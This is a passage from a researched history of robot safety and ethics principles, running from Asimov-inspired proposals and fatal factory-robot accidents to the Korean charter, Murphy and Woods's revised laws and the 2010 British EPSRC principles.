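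Their definition leaves out much of what Asimov meant by harm. It covers only conditions that somebody has thought to list, so emailing the thesis to a rival would count as safe unless the user had forbidden it. The program also has no duty to act to prevent harm. If a faulty disk is slowly destroying the thesis, the condition restricts what the program may do but does not require it to save the thesis. Finally, the planner needs an accurate description of the computer and of what each command does. If that description is wrong, the planner could fail in the same way as the robot that served the poisoned milk.

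Still, this was an advance on "do no harm", because an engineer could test whether the program followed the rule, and someone who disagreed with the list could change it. But the person writing the conditions, rather than the machine, now had to make the difficult judgement about what counts as harm. Weld and Etzioni presented the paper as a call to arms, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way of making them safe.

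### Joy's call to give up research

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read Asimov as a teenager, but he did not think better built-in rules would be enough. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work.

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manufacture of devices on the scale of molecules). He argued that these differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products may be able to copy themselves, so one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups could use them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Butler had considered self-reproducing machines a remote prospect, but Joy expected computers powerful enough for humanlike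 robots by about 2030 and believed that a robot species would soon follow.

His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted international inspection and a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, similar to a doctor's oath, committing them to refuse and report dangerous work. These rules apply to people and are far milder than Butler's war on every machine, but both were meant to stop a technology before it does harm.

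The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But he argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of medical and other benefits, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive the work underground, leaving responsible researchers unable to develop defences. He preferred narrower limits, such as a ban on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a ban would be easier to accept, but inspectors would still have to find anyone who broke it.

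John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected in 2000 that Joy had predicted the future of machines without considering how society would change alongside them. Governments, courts, markets and protesters all influence which inventions people adopt. The spread of genetically modified food, for example, had seemed unstoppable until public opposition slowed it. Much of the earlier forecasting had the same fault. Freitas, for instance, predicted homes full of robots by 2010 without asking who would want to pay for them.

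Their objection works well for products that spread slowly through shops and homes, but less well for the machines that worried Joy most. Protesters, courts and regulators, like Wiener's driver, need time to notice a problem and respond, and a self-copying machine might spread too quickly for them to do so.

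## Why did factory robots manage without such principles, and what changed after 2000?

For forty years, working robots needed no principles of conduct because the people who installed them kept everyone else out of reach. A factory arm did not have to recognize people as long as none came near it. Many of the worst accidents happened when somebody came within reach anyway. After 2000, companies began to sell robots for homes and offices, where nobody can keep people away from them.

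### The robot behind the fence

General Motors installed the first of these machines, a Unimate, at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961 to unload a die-casting press, which forms parts from molten metal (The Henry Ford, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*). George Devol invented the Unimate, and Joseph Engelberger, a company director who loved Asimov's stories, helped him design and sell it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Devol was not sure how to present his programmable arm to buyers until he met Engelberger at a party in 1956 and Engelberger told him, "Sounds like a robot to me."

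The Robotic Industries Association, a trade body quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, says that Asimov's Three Laws led Engelberger to put robots into jobs that were harmful to workers. If so, he treated the First Law as a rule for people to follow, since nothing in the Unimate encoded it. But starting with harmful jobs also helped to win over General Motors. Engelberger was selling a two-ton machine for $25,000, so he had good commercial reasons to choose those jobs and might have done so without reading Asimov.

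The Unimate followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum (Assembly Magazine). Robots of this generation had no information about their surroundings and moved from one programmed point to the next, according to *Dissecting Robotics* (Zamalloa, Kojcev and colleagues, 2017), a history by employees of a robotics company. The arm would therefore make the same movement even if a person was in the way.

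Engineers had to make such a machine safe from the outside. An arm can hit a person only if it moves while the person is within its reach, so a fence keeps people out while the arm is moving. An interlock switch on the gate cuts the power when somebody opens it, so the arm stops before anyone gets in. An emergency stop lets a person who sees danger cut the power by hand. These devices achieve much of what the first half of Asimov's First Law requires, although the machine has no concept of harm or a human being.

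The weakness of this arrangement is that people sometimes have to go inside to clear away scrap, repair the arm or teach it new positions. Some of this work requires the power to be on. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research body, tried to cover these cases in an alert to employers, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). The alert recommends gates with interlocks, and a backup such as a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody breaks one. Operators "should never be in reach of the robot while it is operating". Programmers should run the robot slowly, and anyone who has to work within its range should have a colleague ready to switch it off.

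### The deaths of Williams and Urada

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person known to have died in a robot accident. In the plant's five-storey storage system, one-ton carts with mechanical arms shelved and retrieved castings. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report, says the system was apparently giving workers the wrong number of parts. When Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, as he had been asked to, a cart's arm hit him in the head.

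Williams's family claimed that the system had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton, the manufacturer, alleged that Ford had let Williams in while the lockout system was off and had not sent him to the training Litton provided, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). But the jury found Litton negligent and awarded the family $10 million.

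Litton settled for a smaller sum, without admitting negligence, and tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989). The state's workers' compensation law shielded Ford from sharing the damages, and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses.

The courts treated the machine as a product, as in the first of Lehman-Wilzig's models, so they did not need to ask whether it was responsible. This got the family paid but was less successful at dividing the cost according to fault, because the manufacturer had to pay even if the employer had switched off the safeguard. The Court of Appeals distinguished the duties of the two companies, using rules that applied to people and did not mention robots. A manufacturer must not sell defective products, and an employer must supervise and instruct the people who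 work with dangerous machinery.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, on 4 July 1981. The Economist's *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2006) calls him the first recorded victim of a robot, although Williams had died earlier. Kawasaki had built the robot under licence from Unimation, the maker of the Unimate. Kawasaki Robotics dates that agreement to 1968 and the first Japanese Unimate to 1969.

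Opening the barrier around the robot was supposed to cut the power, but Urada climbed over it, so the power stayed on. Accounts differ on whether he failed to switch the robot off properly or started it by accident. Its hydraulic arm pushed him into another machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. Investigators concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that regulation was inadequate. The plant removed the robot and put fences as high as a man around the other two.

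The robot could not sense Urada, according to a passage from The Economist reproduced in Slashdot's *The Question of Robot Safety*. A First Law in its controller would therefore not have protected him, just as Asimov's robots could not prevent a poisoning they did not know about. Yet the same passage claims that the accident would not have happened in a world where the Three Laws governed robots. A pressure-sensitive mat inside the fence could have stopped the arm without any such law.

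### A safeguard that killed

A third death shows how a safety device can create a danger. In July 1984, a 34-year-old operator was working with a robot at a small American die-casting company. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, call his death the first publicly documented case in the United States, although newspapers had reported on Williams the year before. They define a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, so they may not have counted the storage system in Williams's case.

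NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* identifies the robot as a Unimate. It was unloading a die-casting machine, the same job the first Unimate had done in 1961 and one of the harmful jobs Engelberger had wanted robots to take over from people. Its program had 27 steps and took about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate surrounded part of the robot's working area but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends.

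The operator had completed a week's training three weeks earlier, and his instructors and colleagues had warned him not to enter while the robot was running. He went in anyway, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the turning robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to block the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program had not completed the movement. A worker nearby heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The operator's rescuers could not free him with the robot's own hand-held control and had to fetch another from a second robot. He died five days later.

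Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the main cause may have been the operator's behaviour, but their findings support a less severe view of him. Although he ignored his training, the company had left an opening he could walk through, and neither he nor the managers had noticed that the pole created a place where the robot could crush someone. The investigators also mention that he had nicknamed the robot "Robby", and suggest that workers who think of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to safety, though one nickname is very little evidence for this.

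### Rules that an inspector could check

Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan and found the same pattern. Experienced workers had gone in to fix a problem, got past a safeguard, and died when the robot came from behind and pushed them against something solid. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but later evidence from Japan is similar. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

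Officials disagreed about who was at fault. In 1985 the International Labour Organization blamed human error for most robot accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Two years later a Japanese official said that robots had killed ten workers in nine years, six of them when a robot moved unexpectedly, for example by turning left instead of right, according to the same newspaper's *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. The two explanations are compatible, because a worker may come within a robot's reach by mistake and then be killed when it moves unexpectedly.

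Robots injured workers despite fences, even in ordinary use. Sanderson and colleagues cite 36 injuries to Swedish workers, 15 of them during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation. Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. British safety officials still counted 77 robot-related accidents in 2005, according to The Economist.

In 1984 the Robotic Industries Association proposed an American robot safety standard that required safeguards to match the hazard. Sanderson and colleagues explain that chains, rails and painted lines count only as warnings. A more dangerous robot might need a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate, and one that gives off toxic fumes might need a sealed enclosure. The American standard is ANSI/RIA R15.06, and its international counterpart is ISO 10218.

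An inspector can measure a fence and open a gate to see whether the power goes off. Nobody has to decide what counts as harm or whose orders to follow, as they would for Louis's care robot. The writers of factory rules could also assume that the robot's work mattered less than anyone's safety, and that stopping it was therefore nearly always right.

Some engineers were already trying to make the robots better at detecting people. NIOSH was sponsoring a detection system that combined a light curtain, a pressure-sensitive mat and an ultrasonic sensor. One American manufacturer had developed a robot that reversed when it struck an unexpected obstacle, which might have released the man at the pole.

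### Robots without fences

By 2008 there were more than a million industrial robots worldwide, about half of them in Asia. *Domestic robots* (rm007) quotes a press article about a report by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, according to which a robot sold in 2002 cost less than a fifth as much as an equivalent one sold in 1990, a fall of about an eighth every year. In the car factories of Japan, Germany and Italy there was more than one robot for every ten production workers.

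Robots outside factories were still rare. The New Atlantis' *Home is Where the Robot is* cites a UNECE count of about 12,400 robots doing professional work outside factories, mostly in jobs too dangerous for people, such as inspecting nuclear sites. Many of these robots were as isolated from the public as factory robots were.

UNECE forecast that sales of domestic robots, including toys, lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners, would grow tenfold between 2002 and 2006, or about 78% a year. The industrial robot business was growing by around 7% a year. The domestic category included toy dogs, and would also have included a machine that could lift an old man.

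The products on sale were mostly modest. Zamalloa and colleagues call Sony's robot dog AIBO, released in 1999 at $1,500, the first entertainment robot, and credit the Roomba vacuum cleaner with bringing robots into many homes. In 2005 Mitsubishi offered Tokyo households 100 Wakamaru robots, which were three feet tall and could hold simple conversations, for more than $14,000 each. By 2007 companies could rent one as a receptionist. *Working Robots* (Takahashi, 2006) describes EMIEW, a two-wheeled humanoid that could move around an office at 6 kilometres an hour, about a brisk walking pace.

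NIOSH's rule that an operator should never be within reach of a running robot would make all of these products useless. People have to be able to pick up a robot dog and walk up to a robot receptionist. Designers could make the first household robots safe by keeping them small, slow and weak, as they do with many other appliances, so a Roomba that runs into someone's leg does not crush it.

That solution does not work for a robot that cares for patients, because a robot that lifts people has to be strong and has to touch them. Stopping may not be safe either. If the robot cuts its power while moving a patient from a bed to a chair, the patient may fall or hang there until somebody comes. The robot's designer has to decide which failure is worse, and the answer may depend on the patient. Sawyer (2007) reports in *Robot Ethics*, an editorial in *Science*, that Japan and other countries were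 developing robot carers for their ageing populations, so this was still largely a future problem.

Sawyer also discusses a drone strike on 1 September 2007, when American operators used a drone to find and bomb two people who seemed to be planting explosives near Qayyarah in Iraq. He calls the drone a "quasi-robot" because people controlled it. American troops in Iraq also drove small ground robots by remote control to inspect suspected bombs. Human operators could be held to the existing rules of war, so these machines did not yet need rules for their own decisions. Sawyer worried about what would happen once armed robots could decide for themselves.

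Self-driving vehicles came closer to that point. In the mid-2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles, first in the desert and later in a mock town with other traffic. Organisers could still keep people off the desert course, but a vehicle in traffic has to predict what other drivers will do and decide when to give way, and it cannot stop whenever something comes near.

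### How a robot finds its way among people

Several technical changes allowed robots to leave their cages. Better batteries let a robot carry its own power, so it no longer had to stay in one place behind a fence. Cheaper sensors let it detect walls, furniture and people, and cheaper computers let it combine the sensor readings while moving. Zamalloa and colleagues list more sophisticated sensors and advanced computing among the main features of robots after 2000.

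Cheap sensors often make mistakes, and wheels slip, so a robot is never sure where it is or what is around it. Probabilistic mapping deals with this by recording how likely things are. In one common version, the robot divides the floor into small squares and stores for each square the odds that something is standing there. Every new reading changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if the square is occupied ÷ chance of this reading if it is empty)

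Suppose a sensor reports an obstacle 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is not. Each report of an obstacle multiplies the odds of an obstacle by four, and each report of a clear square divides them by four. If the robot starts with even odds, three reports of an obstacle raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A robot can therefore build a fairly reliable map from an unreliable sensor, provided the errors are independent. If a glass door causes the same error every time, repeated readings add almost no information.

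A robot that relies on such a map cannot be safe in the way a fenced robot is, because the map gives only a probability that somebody is in the way, whereas a gate switch is either open or closed. A designer has to decide how high that probability must be before the robot stops. If she considers a collision 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should move only when the odds that the square is occupied are below 1 to 1,000. If the odds start even and each clear reading divides them by four, they are 1 to 256 after four clear readings, so the robot has to wait. After a fifth they are 1 to 1,024, and it can go.

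If she considers a collision 10,000 times as bad, the robot needs seven clear readings and will be slower at everything. She can't find the right number by measurement. It depends on how heavy the robot is, who lives in the house, and how much delay they will accept for a smaller risk. Factory engineers didn't have to make this judgement, because the fence kept people away from the arm and it could move at full speed.

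### Did pace or setting create the problem?

Between 1961 and 2008, industrial robots went from a single machine on an assembly line to more than a million, and gained computers, programming languages and some vision. Zamalloa and colleagues describe a boom from about 1980 in which annual sales rose by as much as 80%. Safety engineers could keep using fences because a fence protects people from an advanced arm as well as from a simple one. This history does not fit well with the common explanation that the sudden interest in principles arose because robots were developing too fast for ethics and law.

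According to the same history, innovation in industrial robots slowed considerably after 2000, while companies moved their efforts to homes and services. Its writers worked for a company promoting a common system for new kinds of robots, so they had an interest in portraying the older industry as stagnant. But they also report that neural networks, the learning systems that later improved robots' vision and grip, had almost disappeared from practical use in the first decade of the century. They date the revival of neural networks to 2009 and their use in robotic grasping to 2016. The first principles for real robots appeared from 2004 onwards, so these later improvements cannot have prompted them.

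The accidents are better evidence that a robot's setting matters. Williams, Urada and the die-cast operator each died after entering a space that the system's design had reserved for the machine, not because the machine had become too clever. The usual safeguards worked worst when a person and a robot shared a space, which happens briefly during factory repairs and all day with a household robot.

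Setting alone doesn't explain the change either. People have lived with washing machines and lawnmowers for generations under ordinary product safety rules, and a Roomba needs little more. A robot in a shared space raises new questions when it also has to choose between things that people value, as Louis's robot does when Louis falls. To face that choice, it needs sensors that can detect a fall and enough computing power to understand an order. Technical progress was therefore necessary, but it created the problem by bringing capable machines into people's homes, and would have done so even if it had taken twice as long.

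The pace of change affects how much time people have to respond. Factories had used robots for 18 years before Williams died, and for 23 years before the trade association proposed its standard. If sales of household robots had kept growing at the rate UNECE forecast, they would have risen a hundredfold in eight years. A committee that waited for accidents before deciding what to regulate, as the factory safety experts largely did, would have acted far too late.

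Home robots stayed much simpler than people expected, so there was more time than the forecast implied, but officials could not know this. Sawyer reports that South Korea's 2007 ethics charter was meant for a time when intelligent service robots would be part of daily life. He also thought that robots' human appearance made people feel instinctively that a threshold had been crossed, although a dancing humanoid may be no more able to make decisions than a factory arm. NIOSH could measure the gaps in a safety rail and interview the men who found the victim. People who wrote principles for household robots had few such cases and had to work mainly from forecasts, prototypes and stories.

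## Who wrote the first principles for real robots?

Few household robots had hurt anybody by 2004, so the people who began writing principles for them needed other reasons to do so. Some pointed to what had happened in other sciences, and others to forecasts of a robot in every home. Several of the early texts contained no rules.

### Sanremo and Fukuoka

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist who ran a robotics school in Genoa, wanted his colleagues to avoid the experience of nuclear physicists and genetic engineers. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, argued that those scientists had faced the ethics of their work only when dramatic events forced them to. He also cited Joy's article in *Wired* and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Nobel peace laureate who feared that intelligent robots would copy themselves.

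Veruggio's school organised the First International Symposium on Roboethics with an engineering laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and it was held at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. According to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), the speakers included Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoids, and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Veruggio had coined the word "roboethics". Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that at the time the word was in no encyclopedia and could not be found on Google. Roboethics meant the ethics of the people who make and use robots. Veruggio (2015) distinguished this from the ethics of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose its actions.

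The symposium produced no principles. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who analysed the debate, found that some participants considered their work purely technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others wanted robots to respect social conventions and help people, and a third group asked whether rich countries should develop robots differently so that poor countries would benefit too. The participants were unlikely to agree on a code when they disagreed about whether ethics concerned them at all. At the end, the president of the robotics society of the IEEE, an international engineering association, proposed a committee on roboethics, which the society set up that year. The coordinator of EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, proposed a workshop.

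On 25 February 2004, less than four weeks later, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed the World Robot Declaration. Like Asimov's laws, it has three points, but they do not mention harm or obedience. They state that next-generation robots will live alongside people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These are promises about a product rather than rules that a designer could break. The declaration then calls for standards, and for public organisations to introduce robots so that the public will accept them. Fukuoka had its own interest in this because it was trying to attract robot companies. The city's *Where the Robots Roam* (2010) traces that effort back to RoboCup, a robot football tournament held there in 2002.

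### Europe's roadmap

EURON funded the workshop, which met in Genoa for almost a week in early 2006. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) combines contributions from more than 50 scientists and scholars. It divides robots into eight groups, from humanoids to toys and weapons, and sets out benefits, problems and recommendations for each.

The contributors looked only ten years ahead and considered the duties of designers, manufacturers and users. They put aside robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. They thought roboethics had to become established in society before engineers could put any ethics into a robot's control system, though they did not reject built-in rules. This caution fits badly with the introduction's prediction that robots will be the first "alien intelligence" humanity has ever met.

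Veruggio insisted that the roadmap "cannot be a Declaration of Principles", because nobody had given the participants the authority to write one. It nevertheless lists 13 principles to follow, including human dignity, informed consent, privacy and responsibility towards the biosphere. None of them mentions robots. The list closely resembles UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and draws much more on medicine than on Asimov.

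Some of these principles conflict in practice, and the roadmap does not rank them as Asimov ranked his laws. It mentions one conflict, between privacy and the ability to trace what a robot did. If Louis's care robot keeps a full record, an investigator can find out after an accident who gave it which order, but the record also shows when Louis got up in the night and who came to see him. The 13 principles do not specify how long a designer should keep that record.

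### Robot rights in a British horizon scan

In December 2006, a few months after EURON's contributors put robot rights aside, a horizon scan for the British government raised them again. It contained more than 200 short papers on possible developments over the next half-century. One suggested that robots might have rights within 20 to 50 years. They might then vote and pay taxes, and the state might owe them housing and repairs.

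The following spring, British roboticists including Owen Holland, Noel Sharkey and Alan Winfield criticised the paper as poorly informed. They thought it distracted the public from more urgent questions, such as whether autonomous robots were safe and who would be responsible if one killed somebody. Winfield later helped to write the British principles of 2010.

A horizon scan is supposed to include unlikely developments, so one paper on robot rights was not a mistake in itself, but the forecast had little evidence to support it. In 1988 McNally and Inayatullah had expected robot rights between 2013 and 2038. Eighteen years later, the scan gave a range of roughly 2026 to 2056, so the expected date had moved 13 to 18 years further into the future. The critics' questions already mattered in practice, since robots were killing factory workers and armies were using armed machines.

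### South Korea's charter and Japan's guidelines

South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter in March 2007 and planned to complete it that year. The government expected every household to own a robot between 2015 and 2020, according to Lexing (2014). It was also spending about $80 million a year on robot research, Reuters reported, so it was writing ethical limits for an industry it wanted to grow quickly.

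Reports differ on who was drafting the charter. BBC News (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. Two months later, Reuters described a group of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists.

At first the ministry wanted both rules for people and rules built into robots. Ottawa Citizen's *Minding the machines* (2007) quotes its plan for a guideline for producers and users "as well as the robots themselves", and National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) mentions ethical standards that engineers would program into robots. The charter would also protect robots from abuse. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* adds that it would cover rebuilding and destroying robots, which Tezuka's robot law in *Astro Boy* had already covered. Reuters and The New York Sun, in *S. Korea Mulls Ethics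 Code For Robots*, expected the drafters to follow Asimov.

By August the emphasis seems to have shifted towards people. AFP (2007) listed the charter's main aims as keeping humans in control, preventing illegal uses, protecting the data that robots collect, and making each robot identifiable and traceable. A drafter or official could turn each aim into a requirement that didn't depend on a robot understanding harm. The charter would not cover military robots, the machines that most plainly contradicted Asimov's First Law, although South Korea had presented a sentry robot with a machine gun the year before.

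In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio welcomed the charter but thought it would take longer than planned. He said that a charter should contain answers and that researchers in roboethics were still identifying the questions. He was right about the timing. Although Sawyer wrote in November 2007 that the ministry had established the charter, in 2011 a Korean academic was still calling for the country to enact one.

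The plan survived in South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, first passed in 2008, which requires the government's basic plans for the robot industry to cover how to put the charter into practice. The act describes the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots, so the charter no longer included rules for the robots themselves. A decree from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) still has articles on the charter's content and on a robot ethics advisory committee.

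Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued safety guidelines for next-generation robots in 2007. They had more in common with the factory rules for fences and gates than with Asimov's and Williamson's laws, although Sawyer grouped them with the Korean charter as governments' versions of those laws. Under the guidelines, the people responsible for a robot were to identify how it might injure someone, estimate how likely and serious each injury would be, and reduce the risk. They were to remove dangers through design first, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings, because warnings work only if people read them. The guidelines were voluntary. Manufacturers could follow the procedure straight away, but it is little help with Louis's order, because calling his family against his wishes does not injure him.

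### Murphy and Woods rewrite the Three Laws

Robin Murphy works on rescue robots, which are controlled by an operator and often sent to people who are trapped. David Woods studies how people and automated systems work together and how they fail. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) criticised the Three Laws in detail because journalists, philosophers and engineers had begun to use them as a serious framework for real robots. In a 2009 post for her research centre, CRASAR, titled *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Murphy reported that hate mail had already begun to arrive.

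They objected mainly that Asimov assumed robots could make moral decisions and ignored the people who design, buy and deploy robots. They replaced his laws with three of their own.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First | A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm | People must not deploy a robot unless it and the humans working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards |
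| Second | A robot must obey people, unless this conflicts with the First Law | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles |
| Third | A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws |

The new first law makes people, rather than the robot, responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods pointed out that robots could not reliably recognise a human being, and that legally a robot was a product, so its owner or maker was liable anyway. They also thought their own profession had bad habits. In 1995, for example, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits, and was stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wanted every robot to have a safety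 plan and a recorder like an airliner's, and wanted developers to imagine what a panel of experts would write about them after an accident.

This law is much easier to apply than Asimov's, but it is only as good as the standards it refers to, and in 2009 there were few for robots in homes. Unlike Asimov's, it also doesn't forbid harm as such. An army could deploy an armed robot if the robot met the legal and professional standards for weapons, and a care robot would have no general duty to rescue anyone.

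The second law replaces the duty to obey people with a duty to respond to them appropriately. Asimov's robots obey almost anybody, while a robot under the new law could ignore a hacker. If someone lacked the authority to give an order, the robot could politely ask them to have a superior confirm it. In a hospital corridor, it might say "excuse me" as well as avoid a collision. Louis's order would count for more than a visitor's, but the law does not settle what happens when Louis and his nurse disagree about the robot's role.

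To follow this law, a robot also has to work out who people are and what they may tell it to do, which Murphy and Woods admitted would take significant research. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that their laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. The objection does not apply to their first law, which governs people, but it has some force against the second. A designer can give a robot a list of who may order what, but cannot foresee everyone it will meet.

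### The smooth transfer of control

The third law makes the largest technical change. Asimov's robots put their own safety last, but Murphy and Woods thought that many real robots protected themselves too little. People drove bomb-disposal robots remotely, often under stress, with delayed video and poor controls. A robot that had to wait for their instructions before avoiding danger could react too late.

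A remotely operated robot needs some autonomy when its signals are delayed. Suppose a rescue robot is moving at half a metre per second. Its camera picture takes one second to reach the operator, she needs one second to react, and her command takes another second to arrive. The robot travels 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 metres in that time. If its camera can detect a hole only one metre ahead, even an operator who makes no mistakes cannot stop it in time, so it has to stop by itself. Engineers had been able to build such automatic responses since the 1960s. Murphy and Woods suspected that manufacturers left them out because the extra sensors cost money and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

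After the robot stops, somebody has to take over. If it freezes, the operator may not know why and may order it forward into the hole. In a smooth transfer, it would stay in a stable position, show her what it had detected, and wait until she was ready. Designers have to decide in advance which situations call for a transfer, who should take control, and what that person needs to know. Murphy and Woods drew on decades of research on aircraft, where pilots can struggle if an autopilot suddenly returns control after they have lost track of what it was doing.

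Murphy and Woods's law does not always require a robot to give control to a human. In their example, aircraft software may reject a pilot's command that would take the plane outside its safe limits when there is too little time for human judgement. The designer therefore has to identify when the machine has better information or is faster than the person. Asimov's Second Law, by contrast, generally gives priority to the human's order.

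Speedy circled the selenium pool for hours without telling anyone about the gas. Under the new law, it should have retreated to a safe distance, reported the danger and asked for instructions. Powell could then have sent it to another pool. A robot lifting a patient needs a similar plan because it cannot simply stop. It might hold the patient securely while it called a nurse, or lower the patient onto the bed if nobody came.

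Such a robot needs more autonomy because it has to monitor its own limits and the person taking over. Murphy and Woods called this ironic, since they had set out to put people back at the centre.

### What bound anyone, and what came from Asimov

None of these texts was legally binding. The binding rules of the period came from elsewhere, and most were not written for robots. Veruggio's 2005 paper describes one that affected many European roboticists. Anyone who applied for European Union research money had to describe the ethical issues their project raised and how they would deal with them. In the United States, driverless cars on public roads needed permits as experimental vehicles, and aviation rules slowed research on drones. Under Murphy and Woods's first law, developers must take such rules seriously, so following it would have changed the Carnegie Mellon team's behaviour without any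 new legislation.

Asimov's influence was also uneven. In Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018), Winfield credits him with establishing that principles should govern robots, and says that many later sets respond directly to him. Murphy and Woods did, keeping his three-part form but replacing its content, and the first plans for the Korean charter apparently did too. EURON's list and the Japanese guidelines instead adapted medical ethics and machine safety. Winfield's list omits everything from 2004 to 2007, which makes responding directly to Asimov look like the usual way to begin.

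## Why did the British principles of 2010 address people and not robots?

Murphy and Woods had turned Asimov's First Law into a rule for people, but they still expected a robot to work out whose orders mattered. A year later, a British group wrote five rules that all apply to people. Its members argued that no real robot could follow laws like Asimov's, and that people would still be responsible for a robot that could. They also wanted to reassure the public, which is easier if a robot is an ordinary product with an identifiable owner.

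### The retreat

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) held a two-and-a-half-day retreat to discuss robots and society. EPSRC provides most of the funding for robotics in Britain, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. The roughly 20 participants included the roboticist Alan Winfield, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Tom Sorell, as well as people from industry, journalism, psychology, media studies and the performing arts.

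The organisers feared a public backlash. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls being told that the British might reject robots as they had rejected genetically modified food, and that this would severely threaten the economy. Edwards (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, a blog post from the week of the retreat, also mentions the panics over the MMR vaccine and stem cells. She thought Britons and Americans had inherited a fear of killer robots from stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. According to Bryson, the government was worried about particular people spreading fear of robots in the media, and wanted journalists to pay more attention to safety.

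Nobody had asked the participants to produce a document. Bryson suspects the councils wanted only a discussion, or perhaps only to be able to say they had held a meeting. But the academics wanted something to show for their time, so everyone spent much of the last day writing. Edwards had already written three "laws for roboticists" on the back of an envelope, and she credits Winfield with the idea of addressing them to roboticists. A small group that included Winfield and Bryson worked on her draft and added two rules. EPSRC published all five online in 2011, with a commentary and seven general messages.

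The fear of a backlash better explains why the meeting took place than what the participants wrote. When a reader objected that the rules added little to existing law, Edwards agreed, and answered that they were meant to guide designers and users and "above all, to reassure the public". But Bryson reports that the participants, not the councils, insisted that robots are not responsible for anything and that makers should not deceive users about what robots can do. The councils' representatives knew that this would anger some of the researchers they funded.

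### The case against Asimov's laws

Boden and colleagues felt that they could not discuss rules for robots without mentioning Asimov, because his laws were so well known. They argued against using the laws, first because they doubted that a robot could recognise every harm or understand every order. Edwards argued more generally that robots could not understand an instruction in ordinary language, reason with it or be made to obey it, and that this would not change in the foreseeable future.

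They also pointed out that the robots in Asimov's stories are intelligent, yet people and robots find loopholes in the laws. So greater intelligence might not solve the problem, though stories written around loopholes are weak evidence for this.

The most important objection to Asimov's laws in the British principles was that the laws address robots instead of people. A robot, however special, is a tool, and people set its goals. A law has to apply to someone who can understand it and be held responsible for breaking it. The people who design, sell and use robots can do both, so the rules should be written for them.

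The argument that robots cannot understand rules depends on the technology of 2010. It becomes weaker if robots can interpret rules in ordinary language, an ability that developers of robot constitutions in the 2020s rely on. The argument that people are responsible for what robots do could still hold. An employer may have to pay for damage done by an employee who understood his instructions, so a robot's ability to understand an order would not by itself free its maker or owner from responsibility.

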